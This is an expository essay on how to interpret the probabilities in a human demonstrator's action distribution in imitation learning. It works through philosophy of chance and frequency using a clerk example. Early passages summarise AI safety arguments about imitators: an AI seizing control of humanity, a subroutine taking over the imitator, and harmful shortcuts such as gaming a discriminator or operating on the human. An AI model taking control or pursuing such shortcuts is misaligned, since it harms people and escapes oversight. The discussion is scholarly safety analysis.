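# What the probabilities in a human's action distribution mean

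## The human's action distribution and the imitator that copies it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of how a person acted. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, explains that it appeals to engineers because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. One early success the survey describes is ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small neural network learned to turn camera images into driving commands and drove a vehicle across North America.

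Work on AI safety uses the same idea for a different reason: a system that copies a trustworthy person might be trustworthy too. The formal proposals describe that person by an *action distribution*, written π(a | h), which assigns a probability to each action a that the person might take, given everything on record beforehand, h. It is hard to say what these probabilities refer to, because people can see whether a clerk approves or refuses a request, but they can't see a 0.7 probability that she approves it.

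### Why copy a person

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say that writing down a complete and correct objective for a general-purpose system looks impossibly hard. They also worry that a system that learns its objective might learn goals that resemble human ones but differ in ways nobody has checked. Having the system consult a person in unclear cases avoids some of these problems. They then ask what happens if consulting the person becomes the whole objective, so that the system aims to "do what a trusted human would have done", given time to think. They argue that if the system optimises this target correctly, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted human had held the system's capabilities.

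The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states the appeal more bluntly in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital. A "copycat" that predicts what its user would do, and does that, will not plot to take over the world unless the user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) develop this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, easy to distinguish from a human. Most of their paper answers six counterarguments, chiefly scenarios in which a subroutine takes control of the imitator for its own ends. Even if all six replies succeed, the argument still depends on the imitation being close, which requires defining what the imitator has to match.

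The drawback is that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the human it copies, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out. The paper adds that imitators that beat humans typically do so by acting faster and smoothing out human inconsistencies. On some views of what the probabilities mean, an imitator that smooths out inconsistencies is no longer copying the distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a partial way around the limit, which is to predict what humans would do under conditions that have not yet arisen. This can yield better work than that of any human in the training data, but never work that no conceivable human could produce.

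Imitation is also part of systems that aren't pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models at the time as agents that learn from reward but are penalized for straying from a "base policy" that only predicts.

Taylor and colleagues consider a system that receives a question x in ordinary language each round and must return an answer y of the sort that one particular human would give. It has many earlier question-answer pairs from that human, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). They ask how to train the system with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually, and robustly, give good answers. The training needs a measurable score that rises as the imitation improves but doesn't reward harmful shortcuts. Their example of such a shortcut is performing brain surgery on the trusted human to find out what she would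 really have done.

One way to train the imitator is to reward it for fooling a second system that tries to tell human answers from machine answers. Taylor and colleagues note that if this judge can assess grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to be grammatical. *Safe training for imitators* sets out another method for the same question-and-answer problem, in which the imitator gives a probability distribution over answers and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. This scoring rule makes the action distribution part of the training.

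### Histories, policies and scores

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the most general definitions. At each time step, either the human or the machine chooses an action, an observation follows, and both are recorded along with who chose. The *history* h is the entire record up to the present action. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different histories of ten steps, ignoring the record of who chose.

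A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to every history. A *deterministic policy* puts all the probability on one action, for instance π(approve | h) = 1. A *stochastic policy* may spread it over several, for instance 0.8 on approving and 0.2 on refusing. Osa and colleagues treat deterministic policies as a special case of stochastic ones. They say that the best policy is deterministic in most decision problems without an adversary, and that a stochastic policy is useful for modelling an expert whose behaviour is stochastic. The spread in π(a | h) may therefore come from the person or from whoever is describing her, and need not reflect anything about the task.

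The *demonstrator* is the human whose actions the system should copy, and the *imitator* is the system that chooses in her place. If the demonstrator's policy assigns approval a probability of 0.8 after some history and the imitator's policy assigns it 0.75, the imitator is off by 0.05 for that history.

*Log loss* is the penalty −log p for having given probability p to the action that occurred. With natural logarithms, an imitator that gave 0.9 to what the human did pays 0.105, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.605. *KL divergence* is the expected extra log loss from using one distribution when the actions come from another:

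D(π^d ‖ π^i) = Σₐ π^d(a | h) · ln [ π^d(a | h) / π^i(a | h) ]

Let π^d be the demonstrator's policy and π^i the imitator's. Suppose the demonstrator approves with probability 0.8, but the imitator assigns approval a probability of 0.5. The imitator's log loss is then 0.693 whether or not the demonstrator approves. Predicting with the demonstrator's own probabilities would give an average loss of 0.500, so the KL divergence KL(π^d ‖ π^i) is the difference, 0.193. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.223.

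The imitator's expected log loss equals a part that depends only on the demonstrator (0.500 here) plus the imitator's divergence from her (0.193). The imitator can change only the divergence, so minimising expected log loss also minimises divergence, which is zero exactly when the imitator matches her probabilities. Osa and colleagues state the general result that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising this divergence. But the proof takes an average over the demonstrator's distribution, so it assumes that she has one. They describe that distribution as "the empirical distribution over trajectories induced by the expert's policy", which conflates a tally of recorded behaviour with whatever produced that behaviour.

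The choice of measure also has consequences unrelated to what the probabilities mean. Christiano imagines a human who stacks blocks in about three seconds on 95% of tries and lets the pile collapse on the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the human does. If the divergence averages over the robot's behaviour, it is ln(1/0.05), about 3.0, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot with any chance of stacking slowly, because the human never does that. The "best" imitation is therefore a robot that always fails. Averaging over the human's behaviour instead makes the divergence infinite for every robot, because none can stack as fast as the human usually does, so it gives no way to rank them. He concludes that people do not even want a guarantee that the machine will never do anything they wouldn't do.

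His partial remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to perform the task in a way that an evaluator cannot distinguish from the machine's. Here that would presumably mean stacking slowly. This problem does not arise when the machine can produce every action the human can.

### One action for each history

A problem remains even for a machine without that limitation. A history contains everything that came before, so it grows with each step and never repeats. A record of 1,000 decisions therefore contains 1,000 different histories, each followed by a single action. The human either approved or refused after each one, so the observed frequency of whichever action they took is one out of one.

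Log loss alone cannot fix this. If the demonstrator's true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 at every step, her true policy would have a total loss of about 500 nats over 1,000 decisions. A lookup table that assigns probability 1 to each recorded action, given the exact history that preceded it, would have a loss of 0. The table scores better than the true policy on the recorded decisions, but it is useless for decision 1,001.

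Ruling out the table requires an assumption from outside the record. Cohen and colleagues give the imitator a finite or countable list of candidate policies, with a prior weight for each, and assume that the demonstrator's policy is on the list. Their imitator hands the choice back to the human when the leading candidates disagree. One option they give is to weight each candidate by 2 to the power of minus the length of the program that computes it, which makes a long table of arbitrary entries very improbable. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle any philosophical question, because program lengths depend on the programming language and they know of no clear criterion for choosing one.

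The worked example shows how much the list contributes. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She varies her choices because many clients want variety, and she chooses "yes" for each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Four features for each of three clients make twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. The busiest client appears in a quarter of the 32,768 steps, or about 8,000 times, which is enough to see the proportions in the agent's choices clearly.

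They become plain because every candidate on the list depends only on the latest request in the history. The list has no candidate in which the agent's taste drifts over the months or depends on how she slept. If it included such candidates, 8,000 requests from one client would no longer automatically count as 8,000 observations of the same probability.

Cohen and colleagues stipulate that the agent could not write down the probabilities she is using, since she works by intuition, so asking her would not reveal them. Her clients can still detect a wrong mix. A client quits once the recommendations to date are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one he wants. The probabilities therefore matter in the example as features of a long run of choices, but their role in any single choice is less clear.

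The same problem arises in other predictions about people. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) discusses what an algorithm's score can mean when it gives the probability that a particular patient will survive five years or a particular borrower will repay on time. One interpretation groups people by the few facts the algorithm has about them, and the score is the fraction of the group with that outcome. In another, each person has their own probability distribution, and their outcome is a draw from it. This gives every person a well-defined probability, but one that is hard to reason about from observed data.

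### Three readings and a clerk

For a person's actions, three readings of π(a | h) are available.

- On the *intrinsic reading*, the probabilities describe randomness in the person at the moment of choice.
- On the *repeated-trial reading*, they are the frequencies with which each action would occur over many hypothetical repetitions of the situation.
- On the *observer reading*, they describe what a predictor with given information should expect the person to do.

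All three readings resemble positions in the older dispute about probability in general. *A detailed interpretation of probability, and its link with quantum mechanics* (2010) recounts that frequency theories give no probability to an event that cannot recur, and that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed his propensity theory partly to cover single events such as the decay of one atom. The intrinsic reading treats a decision as a similar kind of single event. The repeated-trial reading relies on frequencies, so anyone who uses it must specify which cases count as repetitions, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* defends a position close to the observer reading, namely that every probability expresses a state of knowledge and concerns a single case at the point where someone applies it.

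In ordinary speech people switch between readings of a probability without noticing. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who spoke of an 87 percent risk of breast cancer as her own. The figure apparently came from a company's web page, which gave a risk of "up to" 87 percent by age 70 for people with mutations in either of two genes. She took a proportion in a group as a fact about herself. *Objective Probability* (2013) considers the probability that a friend, Sam, will be at home tonight. Any number looks like a personal judgement, since a good Western in town might draw him out and a chemistry examination tomorrow would keep him in. Yet someone who has known Sam for years also has a fair idea how often he goes to the cinema on week-nights.

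An invented case can be used to compare the readings. A clerk approves or refuses requests. On 60% of days she is lenient and approves 95% of requests of a certain kind. On the other 40% she is strict and approves 20% of them. Her mood lasts all day and follows no pattern from one day to the next. An imitator that has learned these percentages from long experience must decide in her place. It sees the request but not her mood. Her mood is therefore a *hidden state*, which is a fact about the person that affects the action but is missing from the history. Today she is strict. The first request of the day is of this kind, so the imitator has no earlier decision from today that could indicate her mood.

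Christiano does not think it is a serious problem if the human has inputs that the machine lacks. The machine can still try to predict the human from the inputs it does have. An engineer can build this without settling whether the probability that the clerk approves the request on her desk is a fact about her, about a long series of mornings like this one, or about the machine's information.

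## First reading: randomness in the person

On the intrinsic reading, the strict clerk's 0.20 probability of approving the request on her desk is a fact about her this morning, much as her height is. It would hold even if nobody were trying to predict her and she never saw another request. An imitator would therefore have something definite to copy, and its estimate of the probability could be right or wrong.

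### Propensity and objective chance

Popper had held a frequency theory before he set out his propensity theory in *A propensity interpretation of probability* (1959). Rosenthal (2006) explains in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* that, in this theory, a probability is the tendency, or *propensity*, of an experimental arrangement to produce a certain outcome.

Suppose a substitute fills in for the clerk on three of the thousands of requests the office decides in a year. Those three decisions belong to a long series with a stable approval rate, but that rate mostly reflects the clerk's habits rather than the substitute's. A propensity theorist looks instead at the conditions that produce each decision, which here are the substitute, the request and whatever else affects the choice. The propensity therefore belongs to a person in a situation. The clerk's own propensity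 to approve the same request is different when she is strict than when she is lenient.

If a single event does have a probability of its own, what should someone who knows that probability believe? The philosopher David Lewis answered this in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), where he calls the probability in the world *objective chance* and a person's degree of belief *credence*. His *Principal Principle* connects them:

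C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is an event, such as the clerk approving the request, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x. C is a reasonable person's credences before they have any evidence, and E is any further evidence that is *admissible* at that time. Roughly, admissible evidence bears on whether A happens only by bearing on the chance of A. Facts about the past are normally admissible, but a report of the outcome is not.

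Lewis illustrates the principle with a coin toss at noon. The coin has a displaced centre of mass, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. Someone who is still certain that the chance of heads on this toss is 50% should have 50% credence in heads. The earlier tosses are a reason to doubt that the chance is 50%, but they don't bear on the result in any other way. If a reliable witness reports in the afternoon that the coin fell heads, the person's credence should rise to nearly 100%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%.

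Similarly, a colleague who knows that the clerk's chance of approving is 0.20 should assign approval a probability of 0.20, even if the clerk approved the last nine requests of this kind. The colleague's expected log loss is then 0.500, and learning more about the clerk's past could not reduce it. The intrinsic reading therefore implies that some of the loss in predicting a person would remain even for a predictor who knew everything that had happened up to the moment of choice.

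Lewis also covers the usual case, in which people don't know the chances. Suppose someone gives 27% credence to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. Since 62% isn't one of the three possible chances, it describes only the person's state of belief. An imitator that can't see the clerk's mood has to average her two chances of approving, 0.95 and 0.20, in the same way, and the result isn't her chance of approving on either kind of day.

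Chance also differs from frequency. If ten such requests arrive on a strict day and her decisions are independent, the chance that she refuses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Her approval rate that day would then be zero, even though her chance of approving each request was 0.20. Lewis shows that over many trials the frequency will very probably be close to the chance, but it could still be far off. Frequencies are therefore evidence about chances, and an imitator can learn from them.

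### Where the randomness could come from

"Randomness in the person" could refer to at least three things: quantum events, noise in nerve cells, and imprecision in the brain's own computation.

Quantum events are the usual example of objective chance. Loewer describes one version of quantum mechanics in which a system's wave function, its basic physical description, changes deterministically except that at any moment it has some chance of collapsing into a narrower one. In a postscript to *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis guesses that chance is also at work when chemical bonds form and break, when atoms ionize and when bodies radiate heat. If he is right, few places in the world, if any, are fully deterministic. The brain is presumably not one of them, because it depends on chemical reactions and on ions crossing membranes.

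Lewis says this guess is not especially well informed. Even if he is right, the chances may be too small to explain a 20–80 split. If quantum events gave the clerk a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding differently, her probabilities would be intrinsic but far too close to 0 and 1. Quantum events could produce that split only if her nervous system amplified them enough to regularly change her decisions.

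Thermal and synaptic noise is a more familiar kind of variation. Molecules in warm tissue jostle constantly, and a signal that reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, only sometimes triggers the release of a chemical messenger. This need not involve quantum chance. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) gives the example of blue dye in a tank of water. Each dye particle wanders irregularly because millions of smaller water molecules strike it. A probabilistic model describes its path well even if the collisions are deterministic, and the same could be true of a synapse.

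Imprecise computation can produce variation at a larger scale. Suppose the clerk estimates each request's merit with a normally distributed error that changes from one attempt to the next, and approves the request if the estimate meets her standard. If its merit is 0.84 standard deviations below her strict standard, she approves it 20% of the time. If its merit is 1.64 standard deviations above her lenient standard, she approves it 95% of the time. She would approve a request four standard deviations below her standard about three times in 100,000. The same noise therefore leaves her close to random about borderline requests but almost perfectly predictable about clear ones.

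Imprecision produces randomness only if the errors vary. Someone who always rounds in the same direction makes the same mistake every time. The clerk's errors might vary because her synapses are noisy or because different past cases come to mind. Experiments that give people the same choice twice can measure how much their choices vary, though some people also vary them on purpose.

Of these three, only quantum chance would leave her decision open given every physical fact about her. Noise and imprecision can exist in a fully deterministic brain. They would make her decision hard to predict for anyone who lacked the physical details, but those details would still determine it.

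### The demonstrator as a source of random choices

Research on imitation learning often describes people as though the intrinsic reading were correct. Cohen and colleagues treat the human's actions as samples from a single policy, π^d, as if she were a device that draws actions at random with fixed odds. Let θ be the probability of a *query*, a step at which their imitator lets the human choose. The probability that she is asked and then chooses action a is θ · π^d(a | h). For example, if θ = 0.1 and π^d(approve | h) = 0.8, the probability that she is asked and approves is 0.08.

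They also treat randomness as a trait that a demonstrator may or may not have. They criticize earlier work by Syed and Schapire for an assumption "only slightly weaker than assuming the demonstrator is deterministic", which their own theory drops. They say their travel agent couldn't write down "the exact probabilities that she is using", wording that suggests she acts on the probabilities before anyone estimates them.

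The mathematics does not require this picture. A policy is the same function whether the spread comes from the clerk's neurons or from moods that the history leaves out, and the theorems about π^d do not depend on where its probabilities come from. Since a policy can use the whole history, it can give a higher probability of refusal after the clerk has refused several requests on the same day. The theory's language reflects how researchers picture a demonstrator, which is weak evidence about how people choose.

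Engineers sometimes explicitly attribute the randomness to the person. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, recorded a human expert driving in a simulated unprotected left turn and a simulated roundabout. They trained neural networks to output a mean and a variance for the driver's action in each state, assuming a normal distribution. The variance allows for the driver acting differently in the same state. Huang, Wu and Lv call this variation "policy uncertainty" and attribute it to the "potential intrinsic randomness" of the human expert. They distinguish it from "model uncertainty", which comes from having too little training data for some states.

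To estimate both, they trained several networks from different random starting points and combined their predictions:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

Suppose two networks predict mean steering values of 0.1 and 0.3, each with a variance of 0.01. The average variance, 0.01, is supposed to capture the driver's randomness. The variance between the two means, also 0.01, represents the model's uncertainty. The total variance is 0.02.

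But the average variance would also include the effect of anything that influenced the driver but was missing from the recorded state. If she turned sooner when she was impatient, and the recorded state did not include impatience, the networks would all predict a wide spread even if her impatience fully determined when she turned. More driving data would reduce the disagreement between the networks without removing this spread. The word "potential", which Huang and colleagues use, is therefore about as much as the method supports. They did not need to resolve the question, because their aim was to keep a second learning system close to the human's behaviour while letting it explore where the combined variance was high.

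### If the brain is deterministic

The main objection to the intrinsic reading is that there may be no randomness in the person. Suppose the complete state of the clerk's brain, together with the request and everything else that reaches her, determines whether she approves. A description of that state is information about the past, so it is admissible. Anyone who had it and knew the laws would give approval a credence of 0 or 1. But if her chance of approving were 0.20, the Principal Principle would require a credence of 0.20 whatever other admissible evidence they had. These credences conflict, so her chance of approving must be 0 or 1.

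Lewis accepts this conclusion. He writes that a deterministic world contains no chances "save chances of zero and one", and that the same is true of any deterministic enclave within a chancy world. So if the clerk's brain is deterministic and nothing random reaches her from outside, her 0.20 cannot be a chance, even if atoms elsewhere decay at random.

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, reaches the same conclusion on broader grounds. He argues that chance has a role defined by its connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, laws and causation, and that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can fill that role. The connection to possibility, for example, requires that any outcome with a chance above zero be possible given the past and the laws. Under determinism the past and the laws permit only one future, so if the clerk is going to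 refuse, approval is not possible in that sense.

List and Pivato prove that no record of her behaviour, however long, could show whether the premise is true. They take any system whose past leaves several futures open and build a deterministic one beneath it. Each state of the deterministic system consists of a "book", which contains the original system's whole history, including its future, and a "clock", which gives the current time. The book never changes and the clock advances predictably, yet someone who sees only the entry for the current time observes exactly the original system. The construction shows only that erratic choices are compatible with determinism at some finer level, not that a brain contains such a book. List and Pivato can also build an indeterministic system beneath any deterministic one.

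### Chance at a higher level of description

List and Pivato argue that objective chance can exist even if the world is deterministic at the level of physics, because determinism is relative to a level of description. A system is deterministic at a level if its history so far, described at that level, allows only one continuation. A *coarse-graining* groups detailed states into broader ones, as when we describe trillions of water molecules as liquid. Two detailed histories can look the same for a while at the broader level and then diverge, so the broader history has more than one possible continuation even though each detailed history has only one.

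They give the example of a system whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. At each step, s changes deterministically, to 2s if it is at most ½ and to 2 − 2s otherwise. Suppose we record only a letter for each state: A if s is at most ½, and B if it is larger. A system that starts at 0.24 moves to 0.48, which gives A, A. One that starts at 0.26 moves to 0.52, which gives A, B. Both sequences start with A, so the first letter doesn't determine the second.

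The same thing happens at every later step. Each of the eight possible three-letter sequences comes from starting points in an interval of length ⅛, and in general each of the 2ᵗ sequences of t letters comes from an interval of length 1/2ᵗ. Two histories can share their first two million letters and differ in the next. Because the intervals are equally long, it seems reasonable to give every sequence the same chance, so that the letters behave like a series of fair coin tosses.

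List and Pivato then test these chances against six conditions, five adapted from Schaffer and one, on causation, based on a suggestion by Glynn. They apply every condition at the level of letters, so the evidence relevant to the Principal Principle is the full history of letters, which doesn't reveal the next one. They consider bringing in the exact value of s a category mistake, because the function that gives the chances of letters isn't defined for such facts.

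Their account still distinguishes chance from ignorance. A probability is purely *epistemic*, reflecting only missing information, if it becomes 0 or 1 once we take into account the complete history at the relevant level. Before a gambler throws two dice, the chance of a pair of ones is 1/36. After the throw, someone who can't see the dice may still give that outcome a credence of 1/36, but the history at the level of dice settles it. List and Pivato apply the same distinction to human behaviour. Police who knew the whole social history of a city would still have to treat future pickpocketing at the railway station as a matter of chance, but their probability of 1/3 that Jones committed a past murder would become 0 or 1.

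The clerk's probabilities can be worked out at two levels. At the level of mood, a complete history includes the request, her past decisions and the fact that she is strict today. It leaves both actions open, and by stipulation she approves 20% of such requests when strict, so her chance of approving is 0.20. At the level of her full brain state, assuming determinism, each state b leads either to approval or to refusal. The two levels fit together as follows:

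P(approve | strict) = Σ_b P(b | strict) · P(approve | b), where each P(approve | b) is 0 or 1

If 1,000 equally weighted brain states are compatible with her strict mood and this request, and 200 of them lead to approval, the sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20. This morning she is in one of those states, and given that state, her chance of approving is 1 if it is among the 200 and 0 otherwise.

The test also separates two kinds of uncertainty in the imitator's predictions. Uncertainty about whether she is strict today is epistemic, because a history detailed enough to include her mood contains the answer. Uncertainty about what she will do if she is strict would remain even given her mood.

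List and Pivato's argument shows that a chance of 0.20 is possible, but not that any real person has one. They acknowledge that their letters allow many assignments of chance besides the fair-coin one, and they need only one that meets the conditions. Something has to fix the weights on the clerk's brain states, and a stable psychological regularity about strict people and borderline requests might do it. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, relies on regularities of that kind. He argues that sciences above physics have probabilistic laws even in deterministic worlds, and that the probabilities in those laws play the role of chance.

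### Who chooses the level

A critic can reply that the choice of level still depends on the observer. Lewis anticipated a view of this kind and called its probabilities "counterfeit chance". He divides the possibilities into cells in some natural way, so that people can feasibly find out which cell is true but can't feasibly learn anything that would divide it further. A counterfeit chance is the credence a reasonable person would have conditional on the true cell. Lewis thought this good enough for gamblers who believe in determinism, but pointed out that it depends on a standard of what is feasible.

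The clerk's colleagues can find out that she is strict today but can't inspect her neurons, so for them the cell is "strict" and her probability of approving is 0.20. A laboratory with a good brain scanner might split the strict mornings into two groups, with approval rates of 0.05 and 0.35. If the groups are equally common, the average is still 0.20, but her probability this morning becomes 0.05 or 0.35 because other people can find out more about her, even though she hasn't changed.

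List and Pivato accept that people may use a higher level only because their knowledge is limited. But they argue that once the level is fixed, whether a set of probabilities meets the conditions for chance at that level doesn't depend on who is asking or why. They add that anyone who calls all higher-level probabilities epistemic can no longer distinguish the next throw of the dice from a throw already made behind a screen.

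That difference is worth keeping, and some reasons for preferring one level of description to another have nothing to do with ignorance. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that questions about what humans can do belong at the level of the human and social sciences. List and Pivato also suggest that the cause of an action may be the agent's mental state rather than the particular brain state that realizes it. The clerk's strictness explains her refusals in a way that a list of firing neurons wouldn't, because she would still tend to refuse if many of those neurons had fired differently.

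This makes a psychological level a reasonable choice, but it doesn't determine which one to use. "Strict" could be divided into "strict and tired" and "strict and rested", which are also ordinary psychological descriptions and might have different approval rates. A coarse-graining could also leave out mood and keep only requests and past decisions, the information the imitator has. The formal construction allows this level, which would give a third number at the start of the day, between 0.20 and 0.95. If that number counts as a chance too, the intrinsic reading gives the same answer as the observer reading.

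Lyon (2011) argues in *Deterministic probability* that the probabilities in classical statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory belong to a third kind, distinct from both chance and personal belief. He calls it "counterfactual probability", and its main role is to convey what would have happened under other conditions. On such a view, the clerk's 0.20 could be objective without being a chance in Lewis's sense. It would describe how often strict mornings like this one would end in approval if their details had been different.

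The intrinsic reading is strongest if quantum chance has a large effect on decisions, because the clerk's probability would then lie strictly between 0 and 1 even given her full physical state. Otherwise, its defenders must specify a level of description before π(a | h) has a definite value. The formal definition conditions on the history h, but h is the imitator's record, and nobody chose it to match the level at which psychological laws describe the clerk.

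## Second reading: frequencies over repeated trials

A frequency theorist does not have to choose a level at which to describe the clerk, because on a frequency theory no single decision has a probability of its own. On the repeated-trial reading, π(a | h) is the share of trials in which the person would do a if the situation described by h recurred without end. If Nₙ(a) is the number of times she does a in the first n trials, then

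π(a | h) = lim Nₙ(a) / n, as n → ∞

Suppose the clerk would approve 2 of the first 10 requests, 23 of the first 100 and 198 of the first 1,000, and the share approved would converge to 0.20 as the requests continued. Her probability of approving is then 0.20, whether or not she approves the request on her desk.

Philosophers call this *hypothetical frequentism*, because nobody carries out the trials. A simpler view, *finite frequentism*, defines a probability as the frequency among cases that really happen. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) recounts Alan Hájek's verdict on it as "good methodology, bad analysis". Counting is a good way to estimate a probability, but the frequency in a finite number of trials can't equal an irrational number such as 1/√2. Finite frequentism also fails for a policy that depends on the whole history, because no history ever repeats,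 and only imaginary repetitions could give a frequency of 0.20.

This reading is appealing partly because its definition does not refer to what happens inside the person. People who think the brain is deterministic and people who think quantum chance affects every decision can both accept the definition.

The frequency reading also fits how researchers compare an imitator with a human. If the demonstrator approves with probability 0.80 and the imitator with probability 0.75, the difference can't be seen in a single decision. Over 100 independent decisions, the standard error of the demonstrator's approval rate is 0.04, nearly as large as the gap. Over 10,000 decisions it is 0.004, and the gap is obvious. *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (Kumar, 2019), a student review of four landmark papers, describes methods that match how often the expert reaches each state as well as what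 she does there. These methods try to match a frequency over whole runs of behaviour.

### What counts as the same situation

The definition doesn't specify what must stay the same from one trial to the next. At least four kinds of repetition fit the phrase "the situation described by h", and the clerk's action probabilities depend on which kind is used.

The strictest way to repeat the trial is to rewind the world to the moment the request reached her, with every nerve cell in the same state. If her brain is deterministic and nothing random reaches her from outside, every rerun ends the same way, so the frequency of approval is 0 or 1. If quantum chance does affect her decisions, the reruns can differ, and the frequency will almost certainly settle at her propensity to approve. Rewinding therefore returns a frequency theorist to the intrinsic reading at the level of physics, and to the dispute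 about determinism they hoped to avoid.

In a looser kind of repetition, we put the request to her again on the same day after removing her memory of it. She is strict in every trial, but smaller things vary, such as which past case comes to mind. She approves 20% of these requests when she is strict, so the frequency is 0.20. We still have to decide how much the smaller things vary, because removing her memory and restoring everything else exactly would be the same as rewinding. Suppose she approves 30% of these requests on strict mornings and 10% on strict afternoons. The frequency for the same strict day is then 0.20 only if half of the trials take place in the morning.

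If the trials take place on other days, her mood varies too. Over 1,000 days she would approve about 570 requests on the 600 lenient days and 80 on the 400 strict ones:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

An office can estimate this frequency from its records, although she never approves 65% of such requests on any one day. Calculating it also means treating different histories as repetitions of each other, which is harmless here only because her mood follows no pattern from day to day and her standards do not change over time.

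The trials could also involve other people who receive the same request. The frequency of approval then depends mostly on the clerk's colleagues, so it cannot be determined from her percentages alone. In an office of ten clerks with equal workloads, if she approves 65% of such requests and each of the other nine approves 85%, the frequency is (9 × 0.85 + 0.65) / 10 = 0.83. If each of the others approves 30%, it is 0.335.

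All of these are frequencies, so preferring frequencies doesn't settle which one to use. That depends on what the imitator is for. An office that wants the same number of approvals over a year as the clerk would give has reason to use 0.65, while an applicant who wonders how the clerk would have treated him this morning needs a figure closer to 0.20.

### Why real repetition changes the trial

Psychologists who design tests ran into this problem decades ago. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error, and defines the true score as the average observed score over repeated measurements. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, trace the idea to astronomy, where it works well because measuring a star's position does not affect the next measurement. But people learn from a test, get tired and become familiar with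 the procedure, so each measurement can affect the next.

Lord and Novick, whose 1968 book set out the theory, dealt with this by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of being asked, and asks again, many times over. Mr. Brown is unsure of his opinion, so his answers vary. The proportion of favourable answers estimates his probability of giving one.

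If the clerk's memory isn't erased between trials, the frequency could be a very poor estimate of the probability. Suppose she remembers the request and always repeats her first decision to be consistent. On a strict day, there is a 20% chance that she approves every time and an 80% chance that she refuses every time. The observed frequency of approval is then either 1 or 0, never 0.20, even if her first decision was random.

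The definition of a policy leads to the same conclusion. Once she has decided, that decision is part of her history, so asking her again samples π(approve | h′), where h′ is the longer history. This may differ from π(approve | h). Forgetting can come close to Lazarsfeld's procedure. In slides for a lecture on survey research, King (2025) reports that about 25% of people change their answer to the same yes-or-no question when nothing material has changed and they do not remember the first time. But time has passed by then, and other things about the person may have changed too.

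The brainwashing also makes the trials independent, as the frequency definition requires. Independence is usually defined in terms of probability, so a frequency theorist who uses independent trials to define probability is arguing in a circle. Borsboom and colleagues describe a solution from the philosopher Ian Hacking. He requires only that the trials be "unrelated" in an everyday sense, defines probability as the frequency in those trials, and then uses probability to define statistical independence. Mr. Brown's trials are unrelated in that sense because he carries nothing over from one to the next.

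Borsboom and colleagues do not think it matters that nobody could run the experiment. They call it a *functional* thought experiment, meaning that it serves to give a theory's formulas a real-world interpretation and neither supports nor refutes the theory. They argue that the same imaginary long run lies behind confidence intervals and p-values throughout medicine and the social sciences. This is a good defence against rejecting the repeated-trial reading merely because its trials are imaginary, since that objection would also rule out much of applied statistics. But a thought experiment that gives π(a | h) its meaning has to describe the trial fully, and Lazarsfeld does not specify whether the washing changes Mr. Brown's mood. Applied to the clerk, the same procedure gives 0.20 if it leaves her mood alone and 0.65 if it resets her mood to a random day's.

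### Objections to an endless series

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a trial, the definition requires infinitely many trials. Hájek (2009) raises several objections to this requirement in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, and three of them matter most for a person's decisions.

One objection is that an endless series of requests could happen only in a world very unlike ours, with a clerk who never retires or dies and an office that lasts forever. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about how such a series would turn out. It is also unclear why events in that world should determine the clerk's probability in ours.

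The best reply is to treat the endless series as an approximation to a long finite one, as the title of Steeger's paper suggests. In 1,000 independent trials on strict days, the standard deviation of her approval rate would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 0.013, so the rate would almost certainly fall between 0.16 and 0.24. A longer series would narrow the range. This is precise enough for building an imitator, but it does not work as a definition of probability, because "almost certainly" is itself a statement about probability.

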